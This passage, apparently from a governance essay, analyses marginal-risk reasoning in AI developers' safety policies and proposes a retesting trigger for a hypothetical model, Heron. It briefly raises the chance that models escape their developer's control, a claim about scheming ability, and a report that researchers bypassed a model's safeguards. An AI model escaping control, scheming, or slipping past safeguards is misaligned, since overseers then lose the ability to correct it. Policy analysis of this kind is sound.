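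This can reverse the effect of Kestrel's release. Suppose an attacker with both models succeeds 7% of the time, versus 5% with Kestrel alone, and Heron can contribute its part even if the inability claim is true. The 70% of attackers who use Kestrel then gain 2 percentage points each from Heron, or 1.4 points averaged over all attackers. The possibility that the claim is false adds 0.3 points, as before. Heron's expected addition is now 1.7 points, more than four times what it was before Kestrel came out.

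### Harms that need no attacker

So far the harm has come from someone looking for help with an attack, who can choose between models and needs only one capable one. Accidents are different because the victim doesn't seek out the dangerous model. If someone asks Heron about chest pain and gets dangerous advice, the existence of a worse model doesn't make them any safer. Suppose that without safeguards each model gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000 every year. With 10 million users, Kestrel harms 100 people a year. If Heron has as many users and its developer drops its safeguards to match Kestrel, it harms another 100. Williams and colleagues make the same point about models that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts.

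Loss of control doesn't follow the misuse pattern either. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. With ten models, it is 9.6%. Developers train their models in similar ways, so escapes are probably correlated, which would lower these totals. But Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

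Google DeepMind, for example, claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. If a similar model turned out to have that ability, the claim would therefore be less credible but would matter about as much as before. If the chance that the claim was false rose from 10% to 25%, the expected harm would be two and a half times as high, with nothing to offset the increase.

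In a LessWrong post called *Marginal risk is BS*, David Krueger objects to marginal-risk reasoning as a whole. He gives the example of a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Its work wouldn't become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. He also calculates roughly that, with three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's share of the danger should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too.

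A commenter replied with a counterexample. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Whichever gets there first decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

With two developers the risk is 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted that the original calculation was too simple, because the others add nothing once one developer has caused a catastrophe, but correctly said that it works better when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds 0.98 points, almost a third of the total.

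The counterexample also gives little reason to favor marginal risk, since the third developer adds little only because the first two have already raised the chance of catastrophe to 86%. Another reply was that people who build advanced AI don't justify it by marginal risk, because they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that the criticism was aimed at the concept's growing role in institutions, not at any individual's reasons. The companies' published policies support this answer.

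### Anthropic's defence of Fable 5

Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument under pressure in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

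Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, replied that the ability shown in the report was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the controls, reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and the paper reports that all eight other models on Anthropic's list, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said it wasn't geared toward offensive purposes.

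This is a fairly strong substitution argument. Attackers could already download one of the models, and according to Anthropic, the public models it tried found the flaws without any bypass. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself when it had a lot to lose, and it didn't publish the harness, prompts or number of attempts. The dispute over small models and Mythos showed how much those details matter. The comparison also covers only the findings in the report, so reproducing them can't establish Anthropic's separate claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models.

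The argument was about a safeguard, since Anthropic had never claimed that Fable's underlying model couldn't hack. But any developer who had claimed that a model of Haiku 4.5's level couldn't write such a demonstration should have retested that model after this result.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company accepted that the classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often than before, even though, by its own account, other models already provided what Anthropic was withholding.

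Provos complains that Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a turning point for cybersecurity in April and then stressed in June how much could be done with weaker models. The two positions are compatible, because finding a few known, minor flaws is much easier than the work that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Still, a company that picks its baseline after the event can usually find one that suits it. Developers would have less freedom to do this if they stated which baseline they use, as Alaga and Chen recommend.

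### How small increases add up

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. One is "capability gain", which measures how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. The score is low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same. On this criterion alone, a jailbreak that let people build browser exploits would have scored higher in June 2026 than in September, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, even though the exploits would do just as much damage in either month.

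A baseline that moves like this allows the total risk to drift upwards. Suppose a rule lets each new model carry up to 5% more risk than the riskiest one already available. If twelve releases in a row use the full allowance, the risk ends up at

1.05¹² = 1.80

times its starting level, or about 80% higher. An attack that succeeded 1.4% of the time would succeed 2.5% of the time, and no developer would have broken the rule.

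A stricter limit on each release wouldn't necessarily help because, as Krueger points out, a developer can always take smaller steps at the same overall pace. Twenty-four releases that each add 2.5% to the risk raise it by 81% in total. The number of developers also matters, because ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add about 10%.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" in its 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts it with practice in most mature safety-critical industries, which judge risk against preset criteria and a stable baseline. AI developers use different baselines, so total risk could rise unnoticed. Even Tse and colleagues, who favour judging releases by marginal risk, accept that small increases can compound into a large one, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend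 periodically.

The 80% is the most the rule would permit, and the real figure could be far lower. Many releases only match what is already available. Defenders also improve, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include defenders' responses in their method. But a developer who measures only the latest increase can't tell whether defenders are keeping up.

### The race to the bottom

Standards can also fall quickly if every company measures itself against the least careful one, because a single company that drops its safeguards gives all the others a reason to follow. Williams and colleagues think this is plausible unless a government steps in, given how hard the companies compete.

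The running figures show why it would be hard to restore safeguards once both companies had dropped them. Suppose Heron and Kestrel are both closed models with the dangerous ability and no safeguards, and 5% of attempts succeed. If one company restores its safeguards, 70% of attackers use the other model, and the success rate falls only to 3.8%. If both companies restore them, it falls to 1%. Each company can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would lower the rate by just 1.2 percentage points, although restoring both sets would lower it by 4.

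Williams and colleagues compare this to asbestos. A worker spends a career at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable anyway. A company that puts safeguards in place and later weakens them may be in an even worse legal position, because it can't say the risk was unforeseeable.

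If Kestrel is an open-weight model, no one can restore its safeguards, so the 1.2 points are all that anyone can gain from safeguards on either model. Marginal reasoning is therefore easier to defend when the dangerous alternative is open-weight. When the alternative is another company's closed product, the two companies acting together, or a regulator, could still remove most of the risk.

### Keeping the baseline still

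A fixed historical baseline is the most direct remedy for drift. If the rule allowed 5% more risk than in 2023, rather than 5% more than the latest model, the twelfth release would face the same limit as the first. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account.

The Forum also lists drawbacks of a fixed baseline. A company that keeps to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors, and may be unable to maintain the standard unless the whole industry shares it. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline is a poor guide to spending, too. Under one, Heron's safeguards would be valued at 4 points if the inability claim is false, but with Kestrel present, they can prevent at most 1.2.

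The Forum suggests that developers could keep their standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop any one company from undercutting the rest, but it wouldn't raise standards that had already slipped. European transport regulators use a comparative rule that is harder to abuse. According to Williams and colleagues, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

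Developers can use more than one baseline. Alaga and Chen want them to say which one they are using, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Heron's developer could use the pre-AI figure of 4 points to decide whether the ability would be dangerous, and the post-AI figure of 1.2 to decide how much to spend on safeguards. It could publish both figures, with the date and the share of attackers it assumed would switch.

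The combined risk is harder to assign to anyone. Of the 4.1% chance that an attack succeeds, 1 percentage point predates both models, Kestrel adds 2.8 points and Heron adds an expected 0.3. Even if Heron's developer eliminated its share, the chance would still be 3.8%. Williams and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the total rising unless a regulator or some other body monitored it.

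## Writing the response to rival results into policies and safety cases

A developer that waits for a rival's result before deciding how to react can choose whichever reaction is most convenient. Writing the reaction into its company-wide policy or a particular model's safety case beforehand limits this choice. The rule might permit the developer to relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful, or oblige it to retest its own model when a similar one proves dangerous. Published policies contain many such permissions but very few such obligations.

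### What developers' policies contain

According to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Two of the six, Anthropic and Meta, have since rewritten their policies as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

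| Developer | Version | Role of other developers' models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Comparison with competitors can help justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Anthropic must publish the comparison, and its board may have to approve |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions |
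| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models have similar abilities and weaker security | Google may lower its security level |
| Meta | April 2026 | Meta tests a "reference class" of comparable models | The comparison can prompt more testing during development |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | A model that adds little may get a lower risk level |
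| Amazon | February 2025 | Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | A model that adds little stays below the threshold |

Microsoft's and Amazon's wording creates a problem for inability claims because it defines the dangerous ability relative to a baseline of existing tools. Suppose Heron and Kestrel can both write working exploits, and Kestrel is already sold to the public. If Kestrel counts as an existing tool, Heron adds little to it. Heron's developer could then report that Heron is below the threshold without testing it again, even though Heron can do what the threshold is about.

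Meta's 2025 policy had the same weakness. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe wouldn't happen without that particular model. In April 2026 Meta changed its main standard to whether a model would "substantially contribute", which a second model can do as easily as the first. One of the two routes to the critical level still uses the old wording. The new policy also uses two different baselines. Its cyberattack scenarios compare costs with a world without frontier AI, while its definition of an uplift study gives the control group access to existing AI models.

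Of these policies, Meta's comes closest to a duty to retest. For each new frontier model, Meta identifies a reference class of comparable models, its own and other companies', based on their expected abilities, computing needs and planned uses. It tests these models and publishes their results alongside the new model's. During development, it also compares the new model's performance with what it expected from the reference class, and uses the comparison to decide when to test further.

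This could catch a case like Heron's, but Meta wrote it with growing abilities in mind, so a model that did worse than others in its class might not trigger it. It applies before release. After release, Meta promises to update its report promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters the risk assessment. Its examples are a major incident and a wider deployment of the same model, and Meta would have to decide for itself whether a rival's success counted as such a change.

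Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023, it could loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By May 2025, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

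In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, plays down the change, pointing out that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

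Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of it, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

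The same policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, but these mostly strengthen safeguards. For instance, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. None of this requires Anthropic to retest a model because a competitor's model has passed a dangerous-capability test. The policy requires Anthropic to compare abilities when it wants to argue that its own share of the risk is small, but not to check whether its tests missed something.

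### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI added a clause on rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must then meet several conditions before it lowers its own safeguards.

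| Condition | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other model has the ability | Yes if the model is open-weight, only partly if it is closed |
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other developer lacks comparable safeguards | Partly: refusals are visible, but account monitoring mostly isn't |
| The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | No, because the clause sets no figure |
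| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Yes |
| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to validate this | It depends on what OpenAI shares |

The condition about overall risk matters most. In the earlier example with two closed models, 3.8% of attacks succeed if only Kestrel lacks safeguards and 5% if Heron lacks them too, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or almost a third. Heron's developer could call that increase meaningful or not, and no outsider could prove the developer wrong. The result also depends on how many attackers would switch models, which the developer has to guess.

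Staying "more protective" than the other developer is a weak requirement by itself. If Kestrel's safeguards block 10% of attack requests, Heron's could fall from blocking 99% to blocking 11% and still be better. An outsider could therefore confirm that OpenAI had announced a change and, if the rival were open-weight, that the rival was dangerous, but OpenAI would still largely judge for itself whether the change was justified. Williams and colleagues add that companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would assess a competitor's abilities and safeguards.

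The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to retest its own models. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to establish that a competitor's model has a dangerous ability, and that finding would be a strong reason to retest any similar model OpenAI had rated below High. A further condition could require this retest before OpenAI reduces any safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions a general commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, which could cover a rival's result but doesn't refer to one explicitly.

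The clause may not last. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which on 1 September designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, still relied on the framework and linked to its April 2025 update. An auditor should check the current text, along with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document with its own section on analysing systemic risk.

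If a developer used such a clause, outsiders might not find out. OpenAI has promised to publicly acknowledge using its clause, and Anthropic would have to explain its comparison in a risk report. But Google DeepMind's clauses on rivals, as Williams and colleagues quote them, contain no promise to announce anything.

A developer can publicly compare its model with a rival's without using such a clause. OpenAI cited other open-weight models when it released gpt-oss, but it had judged gpt-oss below High, so it had no High-level safeguards to lower. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other models could already do what Fable 5 had done, and then made Fable's safeguards stricter. Astra's Critical rating likewise led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards.

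### Duties under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code comes closer to requiring a retest but doesn't explicitly require one. Under Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers gather information about each risk from sources other than their own model. Market analysis, for example of what other available models can do, is only one of the suggested methods, and developers can vary how deeply they search. But Measure 3.2 requires them to use what they find when designing their own tests. A developer that learned of Kestrel's agent software would therefore have trouble explaining why it left that software out of its next test of Heron.

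Measure 7.2 covers the report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For Heron, one such condition is a similar model passing the test that Heron failed. New models appear so often that a report omitting this condition would be hard to defend.

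Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come about
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate

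Kestrel's result could fall under the last of these even if Heron's developer never listed it as a condition. The developer might reply that a 25% doubt doesn't materially undermine its justification. It would give up that argument by listing the condition in advance.

For each update, the developer must repeat the Code's full risk assessment, apart from any parts that still hold. The Code requires the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the problem. The developer must then give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. Developers must also provide updates for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

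Commitment 6, on security, by contrast, requires developers to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access unless anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption doesn't extend to Commitment 5, which covers safeguards against misuse. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether developers may relax those safeguards based on comparisons with competitors.

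The exemption depends on Heron being less capable than the open-weight Plover, which is the claim in doubt. Heron solved 15 tasks and Plover solved 20, so Heron looks weaker at cyberattacks. But if Heron has latent ability and could solve 30, its developer would be leaving the more dangerous model unprotected because of a faulty test. The commitment also doesn't specify which capabilities to compare when one model is better at biology and the other at hacking. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only after thoroughly eliciting its own model's capabilities, and only if the open-weight model were ahead in every dangerous field.

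The Code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. A developer that doesn't follow it has to show another adequate way of complying. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers enforce the Act, so a developer can't be fined just for breaking a promise in the Code. But if a developer listed a rival's success as a condition in its report and then ignored that success, the report would be awkward evidence in an investigation.

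### A trigger for Heron

Heron's developer could write the following rule into its safety case at release. The numbers are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Comparators | All models that score at most 3 points above Heron on general tests, except those built for hacking. The developer updates the list monthly, before looking at any cyber scores |
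| Test | Heron's 50 exploitation tasks, or a public cyber test for which the developer has fixed an equivalent pass mark in advance |
| Margin | A comparator solves at least 22 of the 50 tasks |
| Confirmation | The chief risk officer decides within 10 working days, with advice from an outside evaluator. If nobody has refuted the result by then, it counts as confirmed |
| Retest | Within 21 days of confirmation: a larger budget, refusals trained away, and the rival's agent software if available. Within 60 days: fine-tuning |
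| Interim safeguards | Filters on exploit writing for unverified customers, no new tools for Heron, and no release of its parameters |
| Ending | The interim safeguards end when the doubt falls below 5%. The claim lapses if Heron solves 25 tasks or the developer misses a deadline |
| Publication | Within 5 working days of confirmation: the rival's name, the test and the score. Within 30 days of the retest: the test conditions, Heron's new score and the remaining doubt |

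The margin is below Heron's threshold of 25 because scores vary by chance. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, a rival that solves half of them on average has a 56% chance of solving at least 25 in a single run and an 84% chance of solving at least 22. The lower mark of 22 also causes more false alarms. A weaker rival that averages 18 would reach 22 about 15% of the time, compared with 3% for 25. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary retest and some restrictions on customers, but missing a capable rival could leave a false claim in place for months, so the lower mark seems better.

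Confirmation is the step where a reluctant developer could most easily stall. Rivals rarely publish enough for anyone to be certain, so a rule that required certainty would almost never apply. Treating a result as confirmed unless it is refuted gives the developer a reason to investigate quickly. The officer should check for leaked answers, a different set of tasks or a scoring error, any of which could refute the result. Failing to reproduce the result through the rival's public interface would not refute it, because the rival's safeguards may have caused the failure. The officer should also have no responsibility for Heron's sales or development, as the Code also recommends.

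Meta's framework contains a precedent for the interim safeguards. Meta provisionally rates a model "high" if it passes the simpler hacking tests, and won't go ahead with the planned deployment until it has run the harder ones. Heron is already on sale, so its developer can't delay the deployment, but it can restrict the riskiest use. It should also avoid anything irreversible during the retest, especially publishing Heron's parameters.

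The deadlines reflect the expected harm from waiting. While the doubt is 25% and Kestrel is on sale, Heron adds an expected 0.3 percentage points to the chance that an attack succeeds. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, that means about three extra successes for every month without safeguards, or ten if Kestrel goes off sale. Fine-tuning has a longer deadline than the first round of retesting because someone has to collect the examples, whereas the retesting takes mostly computer time.

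Suppose the rule had been in force when Kestrel appeared. Kestrel's general score is within 3 points of Heron's, and it solved 32 tasks. The risk officer tries Kestrel's public version, which solves 12 tasks and refuses most of the others, so the result stands and counts as confirmed after two weeks. Three weeks later, Heron has solved 17 tasks in the retest. The doubt falls from 25% to 9.5%, and the interim safeguards stay. About five and a half weeks after that, fine-tuning has also failed to get Heron past the threshold, the doubt is about 4%, and the developer lifts the restrictions.

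The 5% limit is stricter than the 10% doubt the developer had when it first released Heron, because the calculation could easily be wrong. If the retest has a 60% chance of missing a real ability instead of 30%, the final doubt is about 8%, which is still below 10%.

A developer that follows the Code could divide the rule between two documents. Its general framework already has to describe when it runs quick extra tests, and a comparator's success can be one of those occasions. Heron's report, under Measure 7.2, can list the lapse of the claim as a condition that ends the justification. Without this division, every rival's success would trigger a full reassessment before anyone had rerun a task. But if a result is strong enough to undermine the justification before the retest, Measure 7.6 applies however the developer drafted its conditions.

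### When new models appear every few weeks

If two comparable models take the test every month, each with a 20% chance of passing even when Heron lacks the ability, the developer can expect about five false alarms a year. Each alarm keeps the interim safeguards in place for up to 60 days, so Heron could be restricted for most of the year because of an ability it doesn't have. Staff would also learn to treat alarms as routine, which is dangerous when a real one comes.

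A running estimate of the doubt avoids most of this. After the Kestrel episode, the estimate stands at 4%. The developer updates it with each new result and retests only if it rises above 10%. A pass by an independent rival would triple the odds and raise the estimate to about 11%, which would still require a retest. A pass by a model distilled from Kestrel would raise it only to about 5%, and six such models would have to pass before it exceeded 10%.

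The next retest should cover something the previous one didn't. If the new rival used a better planning program or a special set of exercises, the developer should try that on Heron.

The estimate of the deployed model's capabilities has to include rival models' failures as well as their passes, even though a failure counts for less than a pass. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the developer will see too few failures unless it tests the rival models itself. But the developer also has an incentive to collect failures, so it should have to list every rival model it tested.

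### When rivals publish nothing

A rule triggered by published results can miss a capable rival that keeps its model in-house, withholds its cyber scores, or never runs the test. If only 30% of rivals that could pass publish a pass, the chance of seeing one from a given rival is 18% if Heron has the ability and 6% if it doesn't. Seeing none then lowers a 10% probability that Heron has the ability only to about 9%, so an auditor should treat a year without published passes as almost no evidence that Heron lacks it.

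The developer can depend less on rivals' announcements by testing rival models itself. Every quarter it could train the refusals out of the strongest comparable open-weight models and run them on Heron's 50 tasks, and try closed rivals through their public interfaces. It should also retest Heron every six months, whether or not an alarm has gone off. Prompts and agent software keep improving, and a scheduled retest would pick up those improvements even if no rival announced anything.

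Companies can also test one another's models, as some have done, according to Williams and colleagues. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, developers generally have to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. If its agreements allowed, an evaluator with access to both Heron and Kestrel could tell Heron's developer that a comparable model had passed, without revealing which model it was or how it passed.

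The AI Office is even better placed, because it receives the model reports of every developer that follows the Code, normally without redactions. If it told Heron's developer that models of this class could now write exploits, Measure 2.1 would require the developer to take that into account when identifying risks. The European Commission would have to protect the rival's commercial secrets, but a general warning needn't disclose any. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to give such warnings, and requiring them would be one of the more useful changes to it.

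### Retesting before arguing that the claim no longer matters

Heron's developer should keep separate entries in its safety case for how likely the inability claim is to be false and how much harm would follow if it were. Kestrel's release raises the estimated likelihood and lowers the estimated harm.

| Event | Chance that the claim is false | What a false claim adds to attackers' success |
|---|---|---|
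| Heron's release | 10% | 4 points |
| Kestrel passes and goes on sale | 25% | 1.2 points |
| Heron fails the retest | 9.5% | 1.2 points |
| Fine-tuning fails too | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Kestrel goes off sale | 4% | 4 points |

The developer should have to finish the retest before it may cite Kestrel as a reason why Heron's abilities matter less. Otherwise it has a strong incentive to go straight to that argument, which requires no new tests and would let it leave Heron unchanged.

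Retesting Heron also checks the developer's evaluation methods. That makes a retest useful even if anyone can download a model that does everything Heron might do, in which case learning what Heron can do may not prevent any misuse today. If the evaluators missed ten solvable tasks with Heron, they will probably miss some with Heron's successor. That successor may be ahead of every model that attackers can download, and there may be no rival result like Kestrel's to reveal what the evaluators missed.

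Separate entries also make the argument about importance easier to audit. An auditor can accept that Heron might write exploits and still question whether 70% of attackers would switch to Kestrel. If the safety case gives only one level of concern, the auditor can't tell which of the two figures the developer changed.

### The argument from cost and competition

Developers have reasonable grounds to resist such a rule. Few people are good at elicitation, and every retest takes them away from work on the next model. Filters on exploit writing also block honest security researchers, who may switch to a competitor. Safeguards can also use a lot of computing power. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that takes on these burdens is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

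Anthropic gives the broadest version of this argument in its current policy. If one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

A rule that reacts to rivals' results also creates bad incentives. Kestrel's developer could publish an inflated score and force Heron's developer to restrict its product for weeks. Heron's developer might respond by choosing a narrow list of comparators. The rule burdens only companies that make explicit inability claims, so some might make vaguer claims instead.

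These objections are much stronger against the interim safeguards than against the retest. Heron stays on sale during the retest, which takes a few thousand dollars of computing and some weeks of engineering, too little to change which company leads the industry. The safeguards burden customers every day, so it is reasonable to keep them narrow, exempt verified researchers and end them on a known date. If Kestrel's developer has exaggerated, a quick check by an outside evaluator could reveal that before the safeguards start.

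Competition doesn't always favour the less careful company. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that early precautions can prepare a company for later regulation. It is hard to say how much this is worth to Heron's developer. A power company might well prefer a supplier that retests after every credible warning, but a customer who wants exploits written without delay would probably prefer Kestrel.

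The most practical concession is to adjust the rule to the developer's size and the severity of the danger. A small company could rely on a shared evaluator and run only the first round of tests, then move on to fine-tuning if Heron came within a few tasks of the threshold. For a biological ability that could cause mass deaths, the interim safeguards should start with the first credible report, because the possible harm far outweighs a few weeks of lost sales.
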